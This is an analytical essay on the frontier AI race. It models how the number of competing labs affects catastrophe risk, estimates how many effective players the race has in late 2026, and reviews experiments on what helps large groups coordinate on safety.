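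The 75% risk is also much higher than many estimates. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median answers were between 5% and 10%. If the risk were below about 12%, no value of κ would lead three labs to spend exactly half their computing power on capability, because discounting and the shared hazard alone would make them spend more than half.

At 75%, the race is this fast because labs both compete to arrive first and ignore some of the hazard their own work creates. If arriving early did not help a lab win the prize, the three labs would devote 0.33% of their computing power to capability, and the risk would be 12%. If they still competed for the prize but each took account of all the hazard its own work created, they would devote 3.1%, and the risk would be 33%. A common rule would set the share at 0.06% and lower the risk to 6%.

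How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on the order in which the forces are removed. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule if it is done first, but only 39% if it is done second. The average is 65%, which falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25%. So the contest's large share of the hurdle is a poor guide to how much of the danger would disappear without it.

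The effect of adding labs also depends on how Gan counts the hazard. In the main version, each of the N labs contributes one Nth of the total, so four labs working at a given speed are collectively no more dangerous than three. This isolates the effect on incentives, but it means that every existing lab becomes less dangerous when a new one arrives, which is hard to believe if each lab can cause a catastrophe independently.

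Gan therefore tried a second version in which each lab carries a fixed hazard, equal to a third of the original total. In this version, a lab does not ignore more of the danger as more labs join, and the contest part of the hurdle is greatest with three labs. Adding a fourth lab lowers the hurdle from about 8.3% to 8.0%, so each lab may slow down a little.

The total risk still rises. Four labs would each have to reduce their hazard by a quarter to keep the total the same as with three, and the lower hurdle doesn't slow them nearly enough for that. In Gan's calculations, the total risk increased with every additional lab from one to five. This is a numerical result, and other inputs could give a different one.

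If every lab published its capability research immediately, the hurdle would be r regardless of the number of labs, as under a common rule. No lab could get ahead, and each would have to take account of the whole danger because its research would speed up all the others. Real open-source releases are delayed, leave some research private, and also help foreign competitors.

### Do labs race faster when AI becomes safer?

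In Gan's model, requiring more safety research lowers the risk, but the labs respond by speeding up:

| Computing power that every lab must spend on safety | Spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe when racing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% |

When labs do more safety research, a delay reduces the danger by less, but the reward for arriving early stays the same. The labs therefore speed up, which cancels some of the safety gain. They do this mostly by serving customers less, and in the last row they serve none. If a common rule also limited their speed, spending 25% on safety would reduce the risk to 4%.

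Better safety research has a similar effect. If it became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Because the labs speed up, the risk falls only to 66%. Safety requirements still help in this model, but assuming unchanged speed would overstate their benefit. Gan applies this to the White House accord of September 2026, under which labs accepted safety audits but no limit on speed.

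Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two labs that can change speed at any time and risk disaster only when the more advanced AI exceeds a safety level that rises over time. In this model, faster safety progress favours staying within that level, perhaps because the labs give up less speed to do so. However, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the labs can.

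In Gan's model, by contrast, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it, so the labs can't respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh allow such responses but include only two labs, which leaves open whether a larger group could sustain the same restraint.

Competition can also make labs wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can lead labs to deploy too early, especially when they use similar technology. But a lab may also hold back to learn from its rivals' experience, and if several labs do this, there may be too little deployment for the industry as a whole. Racing is therefore most likely where being first matters much more than learning from others' mistakes.

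### AI agents in larger races

Direct evidence on larger races is scarce. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), language models played the race that Fernández Domingos and Han had tested on pairs of people. Players chose Safe or Unsafe development in each round, and whoever got furthest won a prize. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, also played 180 races with three to five players. The table shows how often they chose Unsafe development.

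| Model | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% | 87.0% | 84.0% |

Both models chose Unsafe most often with four players, but neither became steadily less safe as the group grew. The difference between the two models and the effect of instructions were both far larger than any difference between group sizes. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 3% of the time when the prompt described a company's executive as averse to risk and 99% of the time when it described the executive as fond of risk.

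The comparison can't isolate the effect of group size. Players split a fixed benefit in each round, so if everyone chose Safe, each player gained 0.33 points with three players, broke even with four, and lost 0.2 points with five. The larger groups also had longer prompts, and there was no matching set of two-player races.

When the prompt did not describe the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time in the lead and 33% in last place. If labs that fall behind take more risks, a larger race could include more labs with a reason to take them. But GPT-5-nano's pattern reversed when the prompt favoured risk, and GPT-5.4-nano's position made little difference to its choices.

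It is also unclear how well the agents understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time, the effect of a move 22%, and the expected payoff 17%. Qwen didn't play in the larger races, so its scores don't measure the two models that did, but they show that an agent can make valid moves without understanding the game.

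### Worse incentives or less confidence?

In weakest-link experiments, larger groups fail to coordinate because their members are less confident that everybody will cooperate, even though group size does not reduce the reward for full cooperation.

In Gan's model, by contrast, each lab knows what the others will choose, but adding a lab still makes all of them go faster because it changes their payoffs. Even if every rival adopted the speed a common rule would set, a lab would gain by going faster. Reassuring labs about their rivals would therefore not solve the problem, and in Gan's calculations one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

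The two effects can also work in opposite directions. In the earlier example based on Polborn's model, the risk in the safest equilibrium falls from 9.1% with two labs to 4.1% with ten. Suppose each lab also has an independent 5% chance of abandoning its limits, and the risk rises to 50% if any lab does. The chance that every lab keeps its limits is about 90% with two labs and 60% with ten. The overall risk is then about 13% with two labs and 23% with ten, because the larger group's lower reliability outweighs its better incentives.

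## How many players does the frontier AI race have?

Models of the race give different results for two labs than for ten, so using them requires an estimate of the effective number of players, meaning the number of independent decision-makers that matter to the outcome. Counting companies can give the wrong number, because two labs that obey the same government may act as one player on some decisions, and a small lab left out of the count may still be able to cause a catastrophe. For late 2026, two, four and nine are all reasonable answers, depending on the decision and the danger.

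### Counting by share

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the inverse Herfindahl index. They square each firm's share, add up the squares, and divide 1 by the total. For four labs with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%:

0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30

1 / 0.30 = 3.3

The market is as concentrated as one with 3.3 labs of equal market share. By this measure, four labs with 25% each would count as four, while one lab with 97% and three with 1% each would count as about 1.1.

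The same calculation works for computing power. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimated how much of it five American labs were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

| Lab | H100-equivalents in use | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% |
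| Meta | 996,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% |

These shares give 4.5 effective players. The estimates are rough, particularly for Google DeepMind, whose true figure could be as high as 2.5 million, which would lower the number of effective players to 4.1.

The index makes sense when a lab's influence grows with its share. For example, if only the first powerful system matters, and a lab's chance of building it is proportional to its computing power, a small lab will rarely decide the outcome. In a weakest-link game, though, a lab's influence doesn't depend on its share. Suppose a sixth lab joins with 100,000 H100-equivalents, about what OpenAI was using at the end of 2023. The index rises by only 0.14, but if the new lab could cause a catastrophe alone, the number of potential spoilers rises by one.

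Counting by country makes the problem worse. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power and that all Chinese companies together own just over 5%. Treating these groups as two players gives an index of 1.1, which understates China's role because Chinese labs are much closer to the frontier than their share of computing power suggests.

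### How far behind are the followers?

A lab's lag is how long ago the leaders first had a model as good as the lab's current best. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-point gap corresponds to a lag of about six months. The table applies that rate to Epoch AI's scores for models released between February and April 2026.

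| Developer | Model | Score | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | None |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | 150.2 | 8 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 8 months |

The last three developers are Chinese. The order of the first four changes often and is uncertain because the margins of error on their scores overlap. By late November, Google held the top three places in Arena, a ranking based on users' votes between anonymous answers. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of the ranking, lists Meta's best model fourth and Anthropic's seventh. The highest Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 22nd but only 39 points behind the leader. Under the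 usual formula for such ratings, users would still prefer it to the leader about 44% of the time. Users' preferences may not reflect what makes a model dangerous.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. By its count, open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run and modify them, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. But the average gap in score was eight points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the usual rate. The same index can therefore give quite different lags depending on how the lag is measured, perhaps because the frontier advances in jumps.

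Government testers have reached similar figures. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, was about eight months behind the frontier. In hacking tests, Britain's AI Security Institute found that V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). That gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

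Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, made the estimates more contentious. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in front-end coding tests. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot chose which results to publish, so they probably make K3 look better than it is.

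The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together and were less impressed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, but the best models did so about 20 times.

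Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to compare all models on one fixed set. On an old benchmark that every model nearly passes, the followers look level with the leaders. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months. Most of the recent estimates put the lag at four to nine months.

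### A count in steps

A count that suits weakest-link games can proceed as follows:

1. List the developers within a stated lag of the frontier.
2. Merge any whose decisions on the matter are bound together by a shared owner, government or supplier.
3. Add any outsider that could cause the harm in question.

If the race includes only developers within four months of the frontier, the list for late 2026 is OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. A nine-month cutoff adds Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek and SpaceXAI. Including SpaceXAI is a judgement call. It has the computing power, and its Grok 4 was level with the leading models in mid-2025, but that doesn't establish how far behind it is now. Moonshot might belong on the shorter list if developers are judged on coding.

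The second step changes the total more than the first:

| Who decides | Four-month lag | Nine-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab for itself | 4 | 9 |
| China's government for Chinese labs, each American lab for itself | 4 | 6 |
| Each government for all its labs | 1 | 2 |

In a minimum-effort game with c at one half and independent choices, high effort is worthwhile for a player only if each of the others is at least 50% likely to choose it in a two-player game, 79% with four players and 92% with nine. Whether governments can speak for their labs, which would reduce the number of players, could therefore matter more than whether a fifth or sixth lab keeps up.

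Who counts as an outsider in the third step depends on the harm. If the danger is losing control of a system more capable than any today, only labs near the frontier can cause it, and there may be no outsiders to add. If the danger is a cyberattack that current models can carry out, anyone able to run published weights counts. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. UK AISI and CAISI note that the network had no active defenders, so the result is far from proof that the model could cause a catastrophe. But for harms that such models can cause, the number of possible spoilers has no obvious upper limit.

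If a danger begins at a fixed level of capability, a lab's lag only determines when it starts to count as a player. If four labs reach that level in January and the other five are up to nine months behind, all nine will have reached it by October. This has already happened with the simulated network attack, which four closed models completed before Kimi K3 did. A safety measure that has to last for years should therefore be designed for the larger number, even if only the leaders are dangerous at first.

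In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a plan for managing the risks of their most capable models. The count includes only companies willing to publish a plan, so it could easily miss a reckless lab.

### Companies or states?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by one of the competitors, describes a race between the United States and China. Counting states as the players is appropriate for a decision that a government can make and enforce on all its labs. To do so, the government needs the legal power and the will to act, and a way to check whether the labs comply.

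The American and Chinese governments have both shown that they can control some of their companies' decisions. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and the American government restricted it three days later because its cybersecurity safeguards could be bypassed. The restrictions had ended by July 1. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the government also restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that a January 2026 directive in China blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, and that officials told companies not to buy them unless necessary.

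Governments can see releases and chip imports relatively easily, but training takes place inside a lab. A government that can stop a release may not know about a dangerous model that the lab uses only internally. No government can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The number of players can also depend on which decision the same labs are making. The White House accord covers safety audits but not speed, so American labs are closer to a single player on audits than on speed.

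Even a government that wants to act for its labs may not control all of them. Suppose each lab has an independent 95% chance of obeying its government. The chance that all of them obey is then 77% for the five American labs and 81% for the four Chinese labs. Negotiators could treat the race as having two players, but each side should then allow for the chance that a lab breaks the other government's promise even if that government intends to keep it.

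Another drawback of merging labs under a government is that the government can push all of them forward at once if it decides to race. Separate labs might differ in how much risk they accept, and some could hold back while others raced. Having fewer players makes agreement easier only if those players want one, and Anthropic warns that governments in a close contest could become reluctant to pass safety rules for fear of falling behind.

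### Are chip makers and cloud providers players?

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's. SpaceX, which owns a competing lab, has begun renting capacity to Anthropic and Google.

A supplier is a player if it makes its own choices about which labs to serve or what safety conditions to set, and those choices affect the danger. If it only carries out a government's orders, it is a means of control. A company can be both. Google, for example, has its own lab, supplies a rival, and must follow American export rules.

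Two labs should not be counted as one player just because they share a supplier. Google could threaten to cut off Anthropic over a safety dispute, but Anthropic also rents compute from Amazon and SpaceX, and Google would lose a large customer. A threat from all three would be much more serious. For now, shared suppliers are more likely to expose labs to the same shortages and technical failures than to control their decisions.

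Chip makers have a stronger position because there are few of them. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese labs therefore need foreign chips or data centres to keep up. This gives the United States a chokepoint, a place in the supply chain where one government or company can hold back many developers. But the chips also depend on companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, so the United States doesn't control the chokepoint alone.

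The control is also incomplete. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers and other unofficial channels brought over 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024. That is far fewer than the millions in American data centres, but about as many as OpenAI was using a year earlier. American officials have asserted that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, so the American government's control over the supply could weaken if Huawei's output grows faster than expected.

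In *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American labs together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest serves other purposes, but an outsider with enough money could try to rent some of it.

### Is the number rising or falling?

Knowledge spreads quickly in AI, which helps new labs join the race and means that a leader's progress can bring followers closer. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months later. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that competitors learned from o1's release alone that the approach worked and was worth pursuing.

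Followers can also copy a model by training their own on its answers, which is called distillation. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports analysts' view that distillation isn't the only explanation for China's progress, and also credits Chinese labs with using their computing power more efficiently.

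A lab that depends on copying can follow the leaders but would find it hard to pass them, and it would have less to copy if they stopped releasing better models. It therefore counts as a player when considering the dangers of existing models, but not necessarily in a race to build the first superintelligence. A lab that has found more efficient methods of its own counts in both cases.

Publishing weights adds players who don't need to train a frontier model themselves. Their number has practical limits. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter, just holding it in memory takes 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A company or a criminal group could rent that many, but most individuals could not run the model at home. Anthropic also says that Chinese labs seem to be keeping more of their best models private.

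Rising costs tend to reduce the number of players. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Chinese labs also have less revenue to fund catching up. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. DeepSeek has admitted that it lacks the chips to offer V4 Pro to most of its customers.

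So far, these costs have not reduced the number of followers. In November 2025 CAISI saw a growing number of Chinese companies near the open-weight frontier, and the British hacking tests suggest the gap narrowed over the following months. The overall frontier has been harder to reach, and Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 was American.

Anthropic expects computing power to matter more because labs increasingly use AI to do AI research, and a lab with more chips can do more of that research. It argues that tighter export controls and a crackdown on copying could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures. Arbel and Tokson are more sceptical that a lead would last. They accept that leads in chip-making machines and stealth aircraft have lasted for decades, but point out that those depend on factories and on skills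 that are hard to write down, whereas AI methods spread through papers, products and staff who change jobs. They also expect diminishing returns from using AI to improve AI.

If Anthropic is right, all four Chinese labs would drop off the nine-month list, cutting the count from nine to five. The Chinese labs would still match today's best models eventually, so the smaller count would apply only to dangers that appear at the frontier and that the leaders can prevent before the others reach the same capabilities.

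## What helps large groups coordinate in experiments?

A group of nine players, one reasonable count for the frontier AI race, would probably fall to the lowest effort under the rules of the 1990 experiments. Players in those experiments could not talk, reward or punish each other, or refuse to play with someone. Later experimenters relaxed these restrictions one at a time. Letting players choose their partners helped most, and brought even groups of 24 to the highest effort or close to it. Talking helped large groups less reliably, and showing everyone's choices did little by itself.

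### Talking before play

Talk should help in a weakest-link game, because a player who believes that everyone else will choose 7 has no reason to break a promise to choose it too. But the promise isn't fully believable, as Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015) point out in *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure*. A player who plans a moderate effort also wants the others to choose a high one, and so has a reason to announce a higher effort than they intend to make.

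In *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit describe an experiment by Blume and Ortmann with groups of nine. Before each of eight rounds, every player announced which number from 1 to 7 they intended to choose, and all of them saw the announcements before choosing. These groups did better than those that couldn't talk, but only one group out of eight had all nine players choose 7 in every round. This standard is strict, since a group that took two rounds to reach 7 would fail it.

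How a message reaches the players also matters. Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher (2009), in *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency*, had groups of eight play ten rounds and then leave advice for the players who replaced them. Most of the advice was to choose 7 every time. Groups converged on 7 only when every player received all the advice in writing and also heard it read aloud.

Reading the advice aloud made it common knowledge, meaning that everyone knew it, knew that the others knew it, and so on. A player who reads the advice privately may find it convincing but still wonder whether the others have read it.

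Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit tested a recommendation from the experimenters to choose the highest number. It worked in groups that stayed together, but only if an assistant also read it aloud. In groups whose members changed every round, it failed until the experimenters added a bonus for success.

Talk is less effective when effort costs more. Dong and colleagues used groups of four with an effort cost, c, of 0.83, and had one member, the leader, suggest an effort level before each round. In 14 groups that had already fallen to the lowest level, effort rose for a round or two, but all 14 had returned to the lowest level by the end. When groups had such a leader from the start, 4 out of 14 still had a minimum above the lowest level after ten rounds, compared with 3 out of 35 groups without a leader. The result was about the same when leaders instead moved first and the others could see their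 effort, with 5 out of 14 groups staying above the lowest level.

The followers' answers explain the failure. Just after a collapse, about 30% of them would have chosen zero even if the leader suggested the maximum. If three followers decide independently, the chance that they all follow the suggestion is at most 34%, but high effort was worthwhile only if that chance was at least 83%. Six of the 14 leaders who suggested an effort level from the start also damaged their own credibility by choosing a different level themselves in the first round.

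### Showing every player's choice

Players in the 1990 experiments usually learned only the group's minimum, which hides attempts to raise it. If seven of eight players move from 1 to 7, the minimum stays at 1, and each of the seven may conclude that nobody else tried.

Full information about past choices rarely enables a large group to coordinate. In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011), players could look up every earlier choice by every member of their group. With no other help, three groups of 24 players had a minimum effort of 1 in all 30 rounds. Of eight groups of eight, three reached the highest effort for part of the session, but four soon fell almost to the lowest. The paper notes that an earlier experiment had found a benefit from more detailed feedback, which the Copenhagen experiments did not confirm.

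When players see that somebody chose 1, they have reason to protect themselves, and in the basic game they can only do that by cutting their own effort. The information is more useful when they can respond in other ways.

### A temporary bonus

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, tested whether higher bonuses could restore coordination in groups where it had already failed. Groups of four played 30 rounds, with each player choosing an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. Each unit of effort cost the player 5, and each unit of the group's minimum effort earned every player a bonus. For the first ten rounds the bonus was 6, low enough that the minimum fell to zero in most groups. For the next ten rounds, the experimenters raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 in most groups.

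| Bonus per unit of the minimum | Effort cost (c) | nc | Reliability needed from each other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.83 | 3.3 | 94% |
| 8 | 0.63 | 2.5 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 79% |
| 14 | 0.36 | 1.4 | 71% |

Small increases in the bonus raised effort about as much as large ones, although on these figures a bonus of 14 should work much better than a bonus of 8. Since nc was above 1 at every bonus, the potential function was also always highest at the lowest effort.

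Brandts and Cooper argue that the increase works mainly as a signal. After a few rounds, most players understand that they would all be better off at 40, but they don't know when the others will try. A pay rise that they all hear about at once gives them a moment to act together. Nearly all the players raised their effort after the rise, and if enough of them raised it a lot, the others generally followed. Pausing the game and announcing the same bonus again had no such effect.

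Groups that recovered mostly kept up their effort after the experimenters cut the bonus, even when it went back to 6. Everyone choosing 40 is an equilibrium at either bonus. Raising the bonus ten rounds later still helped, but less.

Seeing all four efforts helped these groups recover. In a companion study, Brandts and Cooper showed players only the minimum effort. Those groups were about as likely to fail at first, but much less likely to recover when the bonus rose.

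The main weakness of this evidence is the size of the groups tested, because a larger group is less likely to respond to a signal all at once. Latecomers can still join in the next rounds, as many did in these experiments, but those who responded first lose out while they wait.

### Fines

In *Punishment Fosters Efficiency in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, Le Lec, Matthey and Rydval (2012) had 32 groups of eight play eight ordinary rounds, in which most groups settled on low effort. For the next eight rounds, players in 12 groups could fine each other after seeing everyone's effort. Players in another 12 groups could assign points that expressed disapproval but cost nothing. The remaining eight groups continued as before.

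Each point of a fine cost the punisher 10 cents and the target 20 cents. A player saved 20 cents by reducing effort by one unit. If each unit of reduced effort brings one more point of fine, the fine cancels the saving, and the cost of effort, c, is in effect zero. Large groups in the 1990 experiments reached high effort when c was zero.

The fines helped, but not that much. By the last round, the average minimum in the groups with fines had risen from about 1.5 to 3.7. Eight of the 12 had raised their minimum, compared with none of the eight groups that carried on as before. If fines made no difference, chance would produce a split that one-sided less than 1% of the time. About a third of the groups with fines reached the best outcome or came close, but another third stayed at the bottom. Players did not need to fine each other often, which suggests that much of the effect came from the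 threat. Fining someone also benefits the rest of the group, so each player would rather that somebody else paid to do it.

Disapproval alone raised effort only briefly. The average minimum fell back to 2.6, and only two of the 12 groups did better than before. But Le Lec and colleagues report that effort did rise in an experiment by the economist Dugar, in which groups of ten could express disapproval from the first round. Disapproval may help groups maintain high effort even if it can't restore effort after coordination has failed.

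### Choosing partners

In the experiments by Riedl and colleagues, players in some groups chose their partners as well as their effort. Two players interacted only if both agreed. A player's pay depended on the lowest effort among their partners and was multiplied by the fraction of the group they interacted with. Someone with half the possible partners therefore earned half the amount in the payoff table.

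| Group size | Groups without choice | Groups with choice | Average minimum without choice | Average minimum with choice | Gain in total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 10 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 45% |
| 24 | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 64% |

The averages cover all 30 rounds, including the early ones when players were still adjusting. Nine of the ten smaller groups reached a minimum of 7 within ten rounds. In two of the three groups of 24, everyone chose 7 from the tenth round almost to the end. In the third, one member repeatedly went back to choosing lower numbers, and some of the others eventually refused to interact with that person.

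Exclusion removes the two usual causes of failure in large groups. First, it protects careful players from careless ones. Suppose that in a group of eight, one member chooses 1 and the rest choose 7. A careful player who keeps all seven partners earns 10 points, while one who drops the careless partner earns 6/7 of 130, or about 111 points. Second, low effort is no longer safe. Choosing 1 guarantees 70 points in the basic game, but with exclusion, a player whom everyone drops earns nothing.

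In the smaller groups, players almost never excluded a partner who had made at least as much effort as they had, but they excluded the lowest contributor among their partners 39% of the time. Between 70% and 80% of the low contributors who lost a partner this way then raised their effort. In the groups of 24, the number of active partnerships fell to 59% of the maximum in the third round but was back above 97% by the eleventh.

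Larger groups even have an advantage when players can exclude a partner. Dropping one partner costs a player a seventh of their income in a group of eight, but only a twenty-third in a group of 24. If the eighth player had chosen 6 instead of 1, excluding them would have gained a careful player about one point in a group of eight and 14 points in a group of 24, but lost the player 23 points in a group of four.

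The result also counts against the theory that rare mistakes eventually reduce every group to the lowest effort. Riedl and colleagues calculated that, in their game, the theory predicts this outcome whether or not players can choose their partners. Three groups of 24 are a small sample, but the gap is very large, and the ten smaller groups behaved the same way.

### Shared identity and rivalry between groups

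People may also make more effort for a group they feel part of. In *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection*, Chen and Chen divided students into red and green groups of six and had them play in pairs for 50 rounds, with a new partner each round. Students could choose efforts from 110 to 170, and c was 0.75, high enough for effort to drift down in pairs without a shared identity.

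Assigning students to groups by colour alone made no significant difference. The experimenters then had some groups discuss online which of two artists had painted a pair of pictures. After the discussion, partners from the same group made about 24 units more effort than students with no group, and effort moved towards the maximum in all three sessions. Partners from different groups did no better than students with no group, despite having had the same kind of discussion. Part of the effect may come from familiarity, since students who played within their own group met only five others, compared with 11 for those with no group.

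Chen and Chen explain the result by supposing that players give a weight α to the average earnings of the others and 1 − α to their own. The potential then favours the highest effort when:

nc(1 − α) < 1

For a pair with c at 0.75, α has to be above one third. For a group of eight with c at 0.5, α has to be above 0.75, so each player would have to care more than three times as much about the others' average earnings as about their own. For a group of 24 with the same c, it would be more than 11 times as much. If the model is right, a shared identity strong enough for a pair could have little effect in a large group, but the experiment did not test large groups.

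Competition between groups has improved coordination in somewhat larger groups. Chen and Chen describe a 2002 experiment in which Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel set two groups of seven against each other. The group with the higher minimum effort earned the usual payoffs and the other earned nothing, while a tie gave both groups half. Average effort was 5.3, compared with 3.6 in groups that did not compete. Telling groups about each other's minimum without a contest had no effect, so the prize seems to have caused the increase. A bonus for the winners, with normal pay for the losers, raised the average to 4.5.

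This result is less encouraging if the groups are rival national blocs. The contest in the experiment rewarded the same behaviour that helped each group, and one group's low effort did not harm the other. American and Chinese labs compete mainly over capability, which could unite the labs in each bloc around moving faster and might mean less care. Even if the blocs competed on safety, a catastrophe in one could harm the other. If the labs in one bloc all choose 6 and those in the other all choose 4, the world's minimum is 4, and the winning bloc is no safer than the losing one.

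### Which remedies could AI labs use?

The table ranks the remedies by how strong the evidence is that they raise effort in groups of six or more.

| Remedy | Possible counterpart among AI labs | Condition that may not hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing partners | Cutting a careless lab off from chips, customers or shared research | Leaving a careless player out protects the others |
| 2. Fines | Financial penalties for labs that neglect safety | Everyone can see who made too little effort |
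| 3. A message that is common knowledge | One public commitment by all the labs | Players who trust each other gain nothing by breaking their word |
| 4. Rivalry between groups | A contest between national blocs over safety | The prize goes to the most careful group |
| 5. A temporary bonus | Government contracts or subsidies that depend on every lab passing an audit | The group is small, and everyone gets the same reward |
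| 6. Shared identity | Joint projects between the labs' safety teams | The people who feel the loyalty make the decisions |
| 7. Showing all choices | Audits that reveal each lab's conduct | Effort has an exact measure that nobody can fake |

Choosing partners comes first because it had the largest effect in the largest groups. Fines had a smaller effect, but the comparison was well controlled. The evidence for common knowledge comes from two studies that share a researcher, and other kinds of communication had mixed results. The bonus would rank higher in a list for groups of four.

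Excluding careless players is the best-supported remedy, but it is also the one that changes most when applied to AI. A company that refuses to trade with a careless lab is still exposed to any catastrophe the lab causes. In the experiment, this would be like dropping a partner whose effort still counted towards everyone's minimum. The careful player in a group of eight would then earn 8.6 points after the exclusion instead of 10, so exclusion would serve only as punishment and would also hurt the punisher. The results for fines, which were much more modest, would be the better guide.

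Denying a lab chips is a partial exception, because a lab without enough computing power may be unable to build the dangerous system. That would protect the other labs, as exclusion did in the experiment, but only if the lab is cut off early enough and can't get chips elsewhere, such as through smuggling or from a rival supplier. Losing customers would reduce a lab's income but leave it with the models it already has.

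Audits are probably more useful than their place at the bottom of the table suggests, because fines and exclusion depend on knowing who was careless. In the experiments, a computer reported everyone's effort exactly. An audit would be slower and less certain, so labs might punish a careful rival by mistake or miss a careless one.

To work, a public commitment would need to come from every important lab. Le Lec and colleagues note that the advice in the experiment by Chaudhuri and colleagues had to be both nearly unanimous and common knowledge. The separate safety plans that 12 companies published or updated in 2025 resemble that advice less than a single text signed publicly by all of them would.

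Some labs may prefer to cut corners even when they trust everyone else. Messages and audits alone would not change such a lab's choice, and neither would a small bonus that works only as a signal. Fines and loss of access could still change it, if the lab would lose more from them than it gains by cutting corners.

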